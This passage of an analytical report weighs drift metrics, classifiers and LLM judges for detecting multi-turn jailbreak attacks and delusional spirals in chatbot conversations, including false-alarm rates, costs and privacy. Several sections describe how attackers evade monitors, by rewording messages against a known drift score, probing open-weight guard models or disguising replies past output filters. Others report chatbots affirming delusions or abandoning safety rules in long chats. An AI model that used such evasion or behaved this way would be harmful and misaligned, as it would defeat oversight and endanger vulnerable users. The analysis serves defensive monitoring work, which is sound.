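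LLM judges are no longer expensive for short conversations. Mishra and colleagues estimate that judging one eight-turn conversation with GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.0003, or $300 per million conversations, though they still consider this too costly and slow to deploy even at moderate scale. Their objection is stronger for long conversations, because at the same rate, a judge that rereads everything after each of 100 turns would cost about $0.19 per conversation, or $190,000 per million.

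Text statistics still have an advantage when someone has the transcript but not the model, because only whoever runs the model can read its activations. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model usually can't, and neither can a researcher with exported logs. But both could run an open-weight guard model on the text, and Qwen3Guard's smallest version has only 0.6 billion parameters.

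The statistic's other remaining advantage is that it needs no labelled examples of harm to produce a number. This matters most for delusional spirals, where a classifier trained on the few users whose logs exist might learn their interests and writing styles instead of the signs of a spiral. The statistic avoids this problem only until someone has to choose a threshold, which also requires examples. A probe also needs maintenance, because its weights fit one model's activations and an update to that model can make them obsolete. Drift thresholds need updating when the model changes too, but recalculating an average takes less work than retraining a probe.

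### Which is easier to evade?

Evasion matters mainly for stepwise attacks, where the user intends harm and has a reason to avoid detection. Drift metrics should generally be easier to evade than classifiers that assess meaning.

Users write half of the conversation, so if the service publishes its drift statistic or uses a standard one, they can calculate a message's score before sending it and revise the message until the score is unremarkable. This is usually possible because wording can change a great deal while meaning stays almost the same, as the restyled replies in *ConvoDrift* showed. Keeping the formula secret helps a little, but there are only a few obvious candidates, and an attacker can learn about the formula by seeing which conversations trigger a response.

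To evade a classifier that detects meaning, an attacker has to hide a request's purpose from the classifier while keeping it clear to the chatbot. This is easier when the classifier is much worse than the chatbot at interpreting text. Attackers can also test messages privately against open-weight guard models, but not against a probe inside a commercial chatbot.

The chatbot's replies are harder for the user to control. An attack succeeds only if the replies contain something useful, so a detector that reads them can look for that content. Attackers can still influence the form of a reply, and Cunningham and colleagues found that some had disguised replies well enough to get past a filter that read only the output. However, two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, respectively.

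Reading each reply together with the request made harmful content harder to disguise. Professional testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against Anthropic's older system, which read requests and replies separately, and 2 in about 226,000 attempts against one that read them together. The rate per attempt fell by about half, though this estimate is uncertain because the second system had only two vulnerabilities. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts against the later system with the probe.

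This suggests that a drift metric would be harder to manipulate if it used the chatbot's replies instead of the user's messages. But it would still measure wording, and *PsychoPass*, which used features from both speakers, reached an AUROC of only 0.70 when conversations were of equal length.

CRA-Bench offers some indirect evidence about evasion. Mishra and colleagues describe three tests in which they alter attacks to avoid detection, but they don't report the results. The rewording experiment is a milder test, because GPT-4o-mini's rewordings weren't designed to fool any detector. Rewording lowered CRA-Net's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.83, and on attacks that split up a procedure, from 0.96 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The network had partly memorised the templates. Rewording had little effect on drift and the weighted sum, but their accuracy was already low.

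A second version of CRA-Net stayed at 0.92. During training, the researchers penalised it whenever its internal state revealed the type of attack it was processing, which pushed it towards features that all the types share.

The researchers also added two types of attack designed to defeat the drift signal. The table shows the AUROC for each type on reworded conversations. The third column shows the results for CRA-Net when it was trained without that type.

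| Type of attack | Drift signal alone | CRA-Net, trained on all five types | CRA-Net, trained on the other four | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up a procedure | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Wearing down refusals | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collecting facts about a person | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| First type aimed at drift | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Second type aimed at drift | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

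The two new types weakened the drift signal without making it useless, but they reduced the weighted sum to 0.27 and 0.26. The third column shows a more serious problem for CRA-Net, which averaged 0.63 without examples of a type and ranked two of the five types the wrong way round. An attacker with a new approach might evade it without trying. Qwen3Guard handled every type despite having no training on CRA-Bench, probably because it learned from a much wider range of harmful text.

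Other learned detectors also perform worse on unfamiliar data. Qiu and Li's detector wrongly flagged 33% of harmless inputs on average in datasets it had not trained on, compared with 5% to 15% in familiar ones.

Even the strongest detectors lose accuracy when someone disguises an attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 9% of ordinary single-prompt attacks but 42% of disguised ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% and 21%, respectively. The researchers say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the detector.

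People in a delusional spiral usually aren't trying to evade detection, so a detector for spirals can rely on signals that an attacker could easily suppress. The main exception is a user who starts a new chat to escape the interruptions. Doing so resets anchor distance, but a content classifier could still flag the first message.

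## How many false alarms would there be, and what would they cost?

Harmful conversations are rare, so most alarms from a drift metric would be false. To estimate how many, we can assume an AUROC of 0.70. This is fairly generous because it is close to the best overall results for drift features on simulated attacks, and anchor distance alone did worse.

Suppose also that the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow normal distributions with the same spread. With an AUROC of 0.70, the average harmful case then scores 0.74 standard deviations above the average harmless one. A false-positive rate of 5% requires a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the harmless average, which is 0.90 above the harmful average, so only 18% of harmful cases would reach it.

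| Share of cases that are harmful | Correct alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,830 | 49,500 | 3.6% |
| 0.07% | 128 | 49,965 | 0.26% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 49,995 | 0.04% |

The 1% rate is a round number for comparison. The two lower rates match OpenAI's estimates of the share of users and the share of messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the 0.07% rate, about one alarm in 390 is correct.

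The assumption of normal scores fits at least one real detector well. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector based on a language model's gradients against real WildChat conversations. The version that used three turns at a time had an AUROC of 0.76. At a false-positive rate of 10%, normal scores would give a recall of 39%, and the measured recall was 40%.

A better detector helps, but the threshold matters just as much. This table applies the same calculation to cases of which 0.07% are harmful.

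| AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | Precision | Recall at 0.1% false positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 0.26% | 0.9% | 0.66% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 0.79% | 10% | 6.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 1.3% | 58% | 29% |

A strict threshold makes the excellent detector usable, but the drift metric then finds about 7 of the 700 harmful cases in a million and still raises 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

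### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. According to Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which would make 0.07% about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

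The two rates for psychosis or mania differ by a factor of seven. If affected users send as many messages as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages shows signs. If they send more, the proportion is lower. The base rate is therefore much lower for a detector that classifies single messages than for one that classifies a user's whole week. Classifying a whole week, however, requires linking a person's conversations, which raises privacy problems.

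The 0.07% figure also comes from a detector, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates significantly. Suppose the true rate were 0.03% and the detector caught 70% of those users but wrongly flagged 0.05% of the others. It would report 0.07%, and most of the people it counted would be false positives. The estimate also doesn't measure the rate of delusional spirals, since someone can show signs of psychosis that the chatbot didn't contribute to.

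OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate, and the best later figure comes from a different service, Claude.ai. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It rated 0.076% as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. This is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, since it counts conversations in which the chatbot's replies could mislead, including through invented facts, whether or not the user is ill. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, a figure the researchers regard as a likely lower bound. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis.

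An operator can raise the base rate by monitoring only some topics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. With a base rate of 8%, the drift metric's precision would rise to 24%. But most of that 8% has little to do with delusions. It includes conversations in which users asked the chatbot to judge their partners or write all their romantic messages.

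Monitoring only people with a history of mental illness would work less well, because many of the people at risk would have no history for a service to look up. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 first-hand and second-hand reports of harm. Of these, 32.4% mentioned an earlier mental illness and only 5.9% mentioned psychosis, while a new illness was suspected in 44.9%. The reports came from a survey of people who chose to respond, but hospital data show a similar pattern. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved a first episode of psychosis.

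### Repeated checks

When a monitor checks a conversation after every turn, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of turns. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 turns is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Over seven turns, roughly the median conversation length in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the chance is about 7%.

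In practice the checks aren't independent. A user who is writing a horror story at turn 20 is probably still writing it at turn 21, and a metric that pools several turns uses mostly the same text both times. If the scores effectively changed only every ten turns, 50 turns would amount to five independent checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 5%. The true figure is between 1% and 39%, and an operator can find it only by running the monitor on whole harmless conversations. Dependence also concentrates the false alarms on fewer people, such as a horror writer who may set off an alarm night after night.

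A cumulative-sum rule reduces the number of alarms from brief spikes. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to detect when a manufacturing process had gone out of adjustment. It keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here xₜ is the drift score at turn t, in standard deviations above the average for comparable harmless conversations, and k is an allowance that the rule subtracts at every turn. The alarm goes off when S passes a limit h. The table shows two invented conversations with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

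| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief spike: score | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief spike: running total | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Steady drift: score | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Steady drift: running total | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

A simple threshold of 2.33 would give a 1% false-alarm rate per turn. It would flag the spike but miss the steady drift, whereas the cumulative sum does the opposite.

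With independent, normally distributed scores, this cumulative sum would raise a false alarm every 336 turns on average, compared with every 100 turns for the simple threshold. The chance of a false alarm within 50 turns falls from 39% to about 13%. If a user's scores rose by one standard deviation and stayed there, the cumulative sum would take about 8 turns to react and the simple threshold about 11. (Waiting until simulated replies confirm the risk, as researchers did for online discussions, is a costlier way to ignore brief spikes.)

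Dependence weakens these advantages, because dependent scores can stay slightly high for a long run and the rule adds them up. The rule also can't prevent false alarms when a harmless change lasts. Once the cook in the invented recipe chat switches to travel, anchor distance stays at 0.72 for the rest of the conversation, so the total would keep climbing. Step distance returns to zero after the switch, so a cumulative sum of step distances would be less likely to flag the cook.

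### Moving a threshold to real traffic

A false-positive rate holds only for the kind of conversation it was measured on. Sheta and colleagues found that moving a threshold from synthetic chats to WildChat can raise the rate from 9% to 91%. For a version of their detector that read each user's whole history, the rate rose from 15% to 91%. If 1% of a million conversations were harmful, a 91% rate would mean about 900,000 false alarms.

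Some of the false alarms come from the choice of threshold, which was the one that best balanced precision and recall on a test set in which three-quarters of the conversations were attacks. Such a set favours a low threshold, because it contains many attacks to miss and few harmless conversations to flag by mistake. But the low threshold caused few false alarms on the synthetic chats, so the main cause must be that real conversations score higher than synthetic ones.

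Thresholds did not carry over between models either. With the same threshold, a detector built on Qwen2.5-7B flagged between 39% and 83% of the WildChat conversations, depending on how much of each conversation it read.

Choosing a new threshold on real traffic corrects the false-positive rate but can't restore the lost accuracy. The best version caught 51% of attacks when its false-positive rate on WildChat was held to 10%. If 1% of conversations were attacks, about 5% of the conversations it flagged would be attacks.

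Gradient scores are not drift metrics, but drift thresholds should be just as fragile, because normal drift also varies between services and models.

### Two ways to set the rule

A false-positive rate gives no credit for being early. ERDE, short for early risk detection error, does. Losada and Crestani proposed it in 2016 for research on detecting depression from people's social media posts. It gives each case a penalty and averages the penalties:

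- a harmful case with no alarm costs 1;
- a false alarm costs c, which researchers usually set to the share of harmful cases in the data;
- a correct alarm after k messages costs 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)), where o is a deadline in messages;
- a harmless case with no alarm costs nothing.

ERDE's penalty for lateness is close to all or nothing. With a deadline of 50 messages, the penalty for a correct alarm is 0.007 after 45 messages, 0.5 after 50 and 0.993 after 55. ERDE measures lateness from the start of the conversation rather than from the onset of harm. If a user first expresses a delusion at message 400, an alarm at message 60 would be 340 messages early, but ERDE would still score it as a miss. For chatbot conversations, counting from the onset of harm would make more sense in cases where researchers can agree on when it began.

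Whether a detector seems worth having can depend on c, the damage done by a false alarm relative to a missed case. If 700 of the million cases are harmful, never raising an alarm gives a total damage of 700. The drift metric misses 572 of those cases and raises 49,965 false alarms. With c = 0.0007, the false alarms add only 35, so the total is 607 if every correct alarm is early, which is better than never raising an alarm. With c = 0.01, the total rises to about 1,072, which is worse. The metric breaks even when about 390 false alarms do as much damage as one missed case.

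*Conf-Guard* lets the operator choose what share of attacks to stop. After every turn, it computes a safety score, where lower means more suspicious, and ends the conversation if the score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator needs n known attacks, each labeled with the turn at which it succeeded. The method picks the lowest threshold that stops at least (n + 1)γ of these attacks in time, where γ is the share to stop. With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, (n + 1)γ is 54.9, so the threshold has to stop 55 of them.

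The probability of stopping a new attack before the user sees an unsafe reply is then at least 90%, whatever the distribution of the scores. This probability is an average over possible sets of 60 known attacks, so a threshold based on one particular set can fall below 90%. The guarantee also requires the new attacks to come from the same source as the known ones. In tests that set the threshold on some attack strategies and applied it to others, the detector met its target in most cases but not all.

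The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. A detector that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it, and setting the threshold from too few example attacks can produce such a detector. With 15 attacks and a target of 95%, the rule requires catching 15.2 of the 15, which is impossible, so the only valid threshold blocks every conversation.

The researchers reduce false refusals by adding an outlier score to a classifier's estimate that the turn is unsafe. The outlier score is the average distance from the turn's embedding to the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless ones. This is similar to anchor distance, but the anchor is normal traffic instead of the conversation's opening. A switch from lasagne to trains shouldn't matter if the collection contains other chats about trains.

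The table shows how many attacks succeeded when each detector wrongly ended 5% of harmless conversations. The researchers also tested chatbots instructed to comply with almost anything, because these make the detector's own contribution easier to see.

| Attacks and chatbot | Best single classifier | *Conf-Guard* |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, ordinary chatbot | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Human-written, compliant chatbot | 56.2% | 47.2% |
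| Simulated with Gemini, ordinary chatbot | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Simulated with Gemini, compliant chatbot | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Simulated with GPT, ordinary chatbot | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Simulated with GPT, compliant chatbot | 3.8% | 3.4% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to *Conf-Guard*, because the best classifier in each row was picked after the results were known. The largest gains are on the data that matter most, human-written attacks and real WildChat conversations, but they rest on small samples. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 86 and 89 attacks, so the gains amount to ten and eight attacks. *Conf-Guard* also misses a larger share of human-written attacks than of simulated ones, though this isn't true of every classifier compared.

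A false-refusal rate of 5% is still high for a live service. If 1% of conversations were attacks, five out of six alarms would be false even if the detector caught every attack.

The method would be hard to apply to delusional spirals, because few transcripts exist and experts may disagree about when each spiral began. Harmless conversations are plentiful, so an operator could use the same mathematics to limit false alarms instead. It would record the highest drift score in each of n harmless conversations and set the threshold near the top of those scores. Limiting false alarms to 0.1% of conversations would require at least 999 harmless conversations. Using each conversation's highest score also accounts for repeated checks during a conversation. The researchers didn't test this variant, and it would leave recall unknown.

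### What each response would cost

If one alarm in 390 is correct, acting on alarms is worthwhile only when the benefit of one correct alarm outweighs the harm of about 390 false ones. Whether it does depends mainly on how the service responds to an alarm.

Logging is the mildest response. It uses little storage and the user doesn't notice it, but it helps nobody until a person or another program acts on the log.

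The chatbot could also respond to an alarm by answering more carefully. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes on earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can take into account later. In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations designed to be difficult, its updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others, though OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that a false alarm would do little damage if its only effect were a more cautious reply. However, a language model writes these summaries, so the results don't show how well a drift metric would work as the trigger.

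There would be too many alarms for human reviewers to handle. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, finding one real case at a precision of 0.26% takes about 33 hours of reading. At that pace, a service with 800 million weekly users that ran the metric once per user per week would flag 40 million people and need more than 80,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it reviews.

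A screen that takes little compute can reduce this workload if it rarely discards a real case. Sharma and colleagues screened every conversation with a small model before passing some to a larger one, and the small model kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs. To keep 90% of harmful cases, the drift metric with an AUROC of 0.70 would also have to forward 71% of the harmless ones, so it would cut the larger model's work by less than a third.

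### How people react to warnings

A warning or a suggested break costs the service almost nothing, but it interrupts the user. There is little evidence on how people react. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Reuters story, OpenAI found that when a break reminder appeared, teenagers paused or ended the conversation within five minutes nearly half the time. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its measures work. The article gives no rate for similar conversations without a reminder, and many would have ended within five minutes anyway. It also doesn't report whether the teenagers found the reminders helpful or annoying.

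No published study appears to have measured how people respond when a chatbot wrongly suggests that they are losing touch with reality. The closest evidence comes from forum users of a tool that warned them about rising tension, who considered false alarms its most significant shortcoming. A mistaken hint about someone's mental health could hurt more than one about their tone, and it might also teach people to ignore later warnings, including correct ones.

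An alarm can annoy a user and still be correct. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. People in a spiral may enjoy the conversation and resent the interruption as much as a novelist would. An operator that tuned its alarms to minimise complaints could therefore switch off the useful ones.

### Ended chats, bans and calls to the police

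Ending a chat does more damage, because the user loses the context and possibly some work. It could also feel like rejection to a person in distress. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting another person. That condition depends on what the user means, whereas an alarm for repetitive wording would also flag people rehearsing a speech or practising a language.

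At OpenAI, human review comes before harsher measures. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. The staff can dismiss the alarm, ban the user or escalate the case, and users can appeal. In rare cases of possible acute distress, OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents, sharing only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people.

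OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. We therefore can't calculate how many were mistaken. In one case, a farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A drift score could not have shown whether the alarm was right, because it contains no information about intent.

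### Privacy and the people wrongly flagged

When an alarm leads to review, a stranger reads someone's conversation. At a precision of 0.26%, reviewers would read the private messages of about 390 people to find one who might need help. OpenAI's reviewers have limited access to user information and work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. These safeguards reduce the harm from each review, but reviewers would still have to read the same number of conversations.

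A logged alarm that marks someone as possibly delusional could embarrass them even if it is false, and others may be able to obtain it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of user data in the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests. To detect spirals that run across sessions, the service would have to keep a record for each user over weeks, which makes the log more revealing. Deleting scores after a short period would limit this risk, but the service would then miss slower spirals.

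Some users would trigger more false alarms than others. Sheta and colleagues note that harmless conversations include role-play and emotionally intense discussions, which their detector can rate as more attack-like than real attacks. Fiction writers would probably set off drift alarms too, because plots are meant to change in mood and subject. People who write about grief may return to the same loss for weeks in negative language, which lowers sentiment scores and keeps step distance small. In research on model activations, philosophical discussions about AI moved chatbots far from their normal persona even when nothing was wrong.

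Second-language speakers are at particular risk of false alarms from vocabulary measures. Someone with a smaller English vocabulary will tend to repeat words, which lowers lexical diversity and could be mistaken for circular dialogue. If their scores were on average half a standard deviation closer to the alarm threshold than other users' scores, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of other users would wrongly flag 12.6% of second-language speakers. No study appears to have measured this gap for drift metrics on chatbot conversations. Comparing users' messages with their own earlier ones should reduce the gap, but new users have no earlier messages, and the earlier messages of someone already in a spiral would be a misleading baseline.

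### The cost of missing harm

The harm from false alarms has to be weighed against what happens when no alarm goes off. Fortune reports that Allan Brooks got out of his three-week spiral with the help of another chatbot, Google Gemini, and was left worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Ending the spiral a week earlier would have been well worth an unnecessary question about how he was sleeping. Preventing one of the deaths linked to chatbots would justify such a question even more.

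Tests of ChatGPT's alerts for parents show how a system that is cautious about sending alerts can fail. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) found that explicit discussions of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the wider test produced two alerts. Recall can't be calculated as 2 in 450, because one alert could cover many prompts and not every prompt should trigger one.

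OpenAI disputes the findings. According to 凤凰网, the company said that linking the accounts and activating the alerts can take hours, and that most of the tests probably ended before the alerts were active. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked long enough but none received a timely alert, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alerts. If they are right, the alerts would come too late for a teenager in immediate danger.

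These failures don't support the use of drift metrics, because the testers discussed suicide explicitly. A content classifier should catch such messages, while a drift metric might miss them if the subject came up in the first message and never changed. With the assumptions used here, the metric would miss 82% of harmful cases even with 50,000 false alarms per million. If an operator lowered the threshold enough to miss only half of the harmful cases, the false-positive rate would rise to 23%. That rate might be tolerable if the only result were a more careful reply, but it would be too high for any response that involves a reviewer, a parent or the police.

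## Where could drift metrics be useful in a deployed service?

A detector can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong, as long as nobody acts on one flag alone. A drift metric could be used to select conversations for a better detector to check, or as one input to a learned classifier. It could also show that a new model behaves differently, or help researchers find transcripts worth reading. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe how they handle long conversations, but neither says it uses a drift metric for any of these purposes.

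### What the companies say they run

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then break its own rules many messages later. The company said it blocked replies that its classifiers found went against the model's safety training, and that ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions. Safety researchers had proposed such breaks months earlier, but according to MIT Media Lab, some people at the company thought the study behind the idea was too small.

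OpenAI then tried changing the model partway through a conversation. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chose the model for each message and that any switch was temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

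In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and Go plans to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Storyboard18 reports that the change also ended the routing of sensitive conversations, and that OpenAI considered its default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, good enough to handle them.

The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 carry information from one conversation to the next, so they can help with risks that span several conversations, which anchor distance misses. In tests across several conversations, OpenAI found that its updates improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes.

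Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and shows a banner with sources of help. In December 2025, Anthropic said the classifier also flags fiction centred on these subjects. For most detectors, flagging a novelist would be a false alarm, but Anthropic does it on purpose, and the banner is only a small inconvenience to them.

Anthropic's tests show why long conversations need attention. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The scenarios also varied in severity, so length may not explain the whole gap. In another test, Opus 4.5 continued real conversations in which an older model might have been too agreeable, and it corrected course only 10% of the time. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed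 no correction.

Anthropic also has a safeguard for long chats. The April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, describe a "long_conversation_reminder" that the company adds to the end of a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. Anthropic sends its reminders when a message triggers a classifier or when "some other condition has been met". It doesn't specify the trigger for this one, though the name suggests that length matters.

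It is unclear whether the reminder still works this way. By November 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* said that the company publishes one version of the core instructions for each current model and uses unpublished versions in other chats. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending a conversation that were missing from its published instructions.

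None of these descriptions mentions lexical diversity, sentiment trajectories or semantic distance. OpenAI lists its detection tools as classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching (which recognises known files by a digital fingerprint), blocklists and "other monitoring systems". The last group could include a drift metric. Of the named tools, blocklists are the most similar to drift metrics because they resemble the word lists used to measure target-vocabulary density, but a match doesn't show that a conversation has changed.

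### Legal duties to detect suicidal thoughts

California's governor approved SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), in October 2025. Under the law, operators may offer a companion chatbot only if they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to crisis services "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and operators must publish its details.

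The California Legislature also requires operators to report every year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports must cover protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation, and the office will post data from the reports online. People injured by a violation can sue.

A drift metric couldn't meet the referral duty by itself, because the duty depends on what a user expresses. Anthropic has published a protocol that largely overlaps with this duty and uses automated detection followed by a referral. In it, the company commits to evaluating its detectors regularly but gives no recall or false-positive rate.

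### Choosing which chats a costlier model reads

The most obvious use for a drift metric is as a first stage that scores every conversation and passes the highest-scoring ones to an LLM judge. This saves money, but the judge can only detect harmful conversations that the first stage passes on. If the first stage has a recall of 18%, even a perfect judge would miss 82% of the harmful conversations.

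Mishra and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.0003 for eight turns. At that rate, reading a 100-turn conversation once costs $0.00375. The table assumes a million such conversations, of which 700 are harmful, a drift metric with an AUROC of 0.70, and a judge that detects 90% of the harmful conversations it reads.

| Harmless chats passed to the judge | Cost of the judge | Harmful chats passed on | Harmful chats the judge finds |
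|---|---|---|---|
| All (no first stage) | $3,750 | 700 | 630 |
| 71% | $2,650 | 630 | 567 |
| 23% | $860 | 350 | 315 |
| 5% | $190 | 128 | 115 |

The strictest filter saves about $3,560 but misses 515 harmful conversations that the judge would have found, so it saves about $7 per missed conversation. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a service might prefer a more expensive judge. But even if the judge's price were 100 times higher, the filter would save only about $700 per missed conversation, which is hard to justify if the harm could be a psychotic episode or a death.

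Live monitoring costs more, but having the judge reread each conversation every ten turns instead of after every turn would cut the cost from about $190,000 to about $21,000 per million conversations. This saves 89% and delays an alarm by at most nine turns, while the strictest drift filter saves 95% but misses most of the cases. Checking every ten turns would usually be the better choice for delusional spirals, which can last weeks, but the delay could be too long for stepwise attacks.

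A first-stage filter also reduces the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations it reads, the strictest filter cuts its false alarms from about 10,000 to 500. Raising the judge's own threshold could achieve the same reduction while missing fewer harmful conversations. If the judge's scores follow normal distributions, it would find about 437 harmful conversations with 500 false alarms, compared with 115 with the filter.

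The drift metric is useful for selecting conversations to review if the service can run the judge on only a small share of its traffic. A random 5% of conversations would contain about 35 of the 700 harmful ones, whereas the 5% with the highest drift scores would contain 128. Where a small guard model or an activation probe is available, it would probably make a better first stage because both are more accurate on stepwise attacks.

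The judge may also perform poorly on long transcripts. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* describes a 2026 Anthropic study in which frontier models missed "subtly dangerous action" up to 30 times more often when it came near the end of a long interaction. A service could divide long conversations into sections for the judge to read separately. It might use step distance or sudden changes in vocabulary to choose where to divide them. Because this would discard no text, a badly chosen division would do less damage than a bad filter.

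### Adding drift to a learned classifier

A drift metric can help a classifier only if it contains information the classifier lacks. Suppose the classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 and the metric has an AUROC of 0.70. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier alone has a recall of 57%. If both scores are normally distributed, and are unrelated to each other among harmful conversations and among harmless ones, the best combination raises recall to 62% at the same false-positive rate.

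That is the gain under favourable conditions. For two signals that separate harmful from harmless conversations by d₁ and d₂ standard deviations, and whose scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, the combined separation is

√[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)].

Here d₁ is 1.81 and d₂ is 0.74. With a correlation of 0.2, recall is only 58%, and at 0.41 the drift metric adds nothing. Some correlation is likely, because a classifier that reads the whole conversation can already respond to changes of subject and tone.

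Drift is more likely to help a classifier that reads one message at a time, because it could add the conversation history that the classifier lacks. A running record of the classifier's own scores would also do this and would be easier to interpret.

A service can test whether the drift metric helps by training the classifier with and without it on the same conversations, then comparing recall at the false-positive rate the service intends to use. In tests on synthetic attacks, a weighted sum of signals did better without drift, which gives little reason to expect a large gain.

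### Watching for changes across all conversations

Drift metrics are more promising for monitoring all conversations together, because errors on individual conversations matter less in a large average. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a day and the metric normally flags 5% of them. If the conversations are independent, the standard error of the daily rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100,000), or 0.069 percentage points. A rise to 5.3% after a model update would be about four standard errors above a known baseline. A rise that large would almost never happen by chance alone, even though most of the flags would still be wrong.

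Conversations with the same person are correlated, which makes the rise less certain. If each user has five conversations and the flags on them have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the rise is about three standard errors. The rate also changes with weekends, school terms and the news. If it normally moves by 0.2 points from day to day, a rise of 0.3 points is unremarkable.

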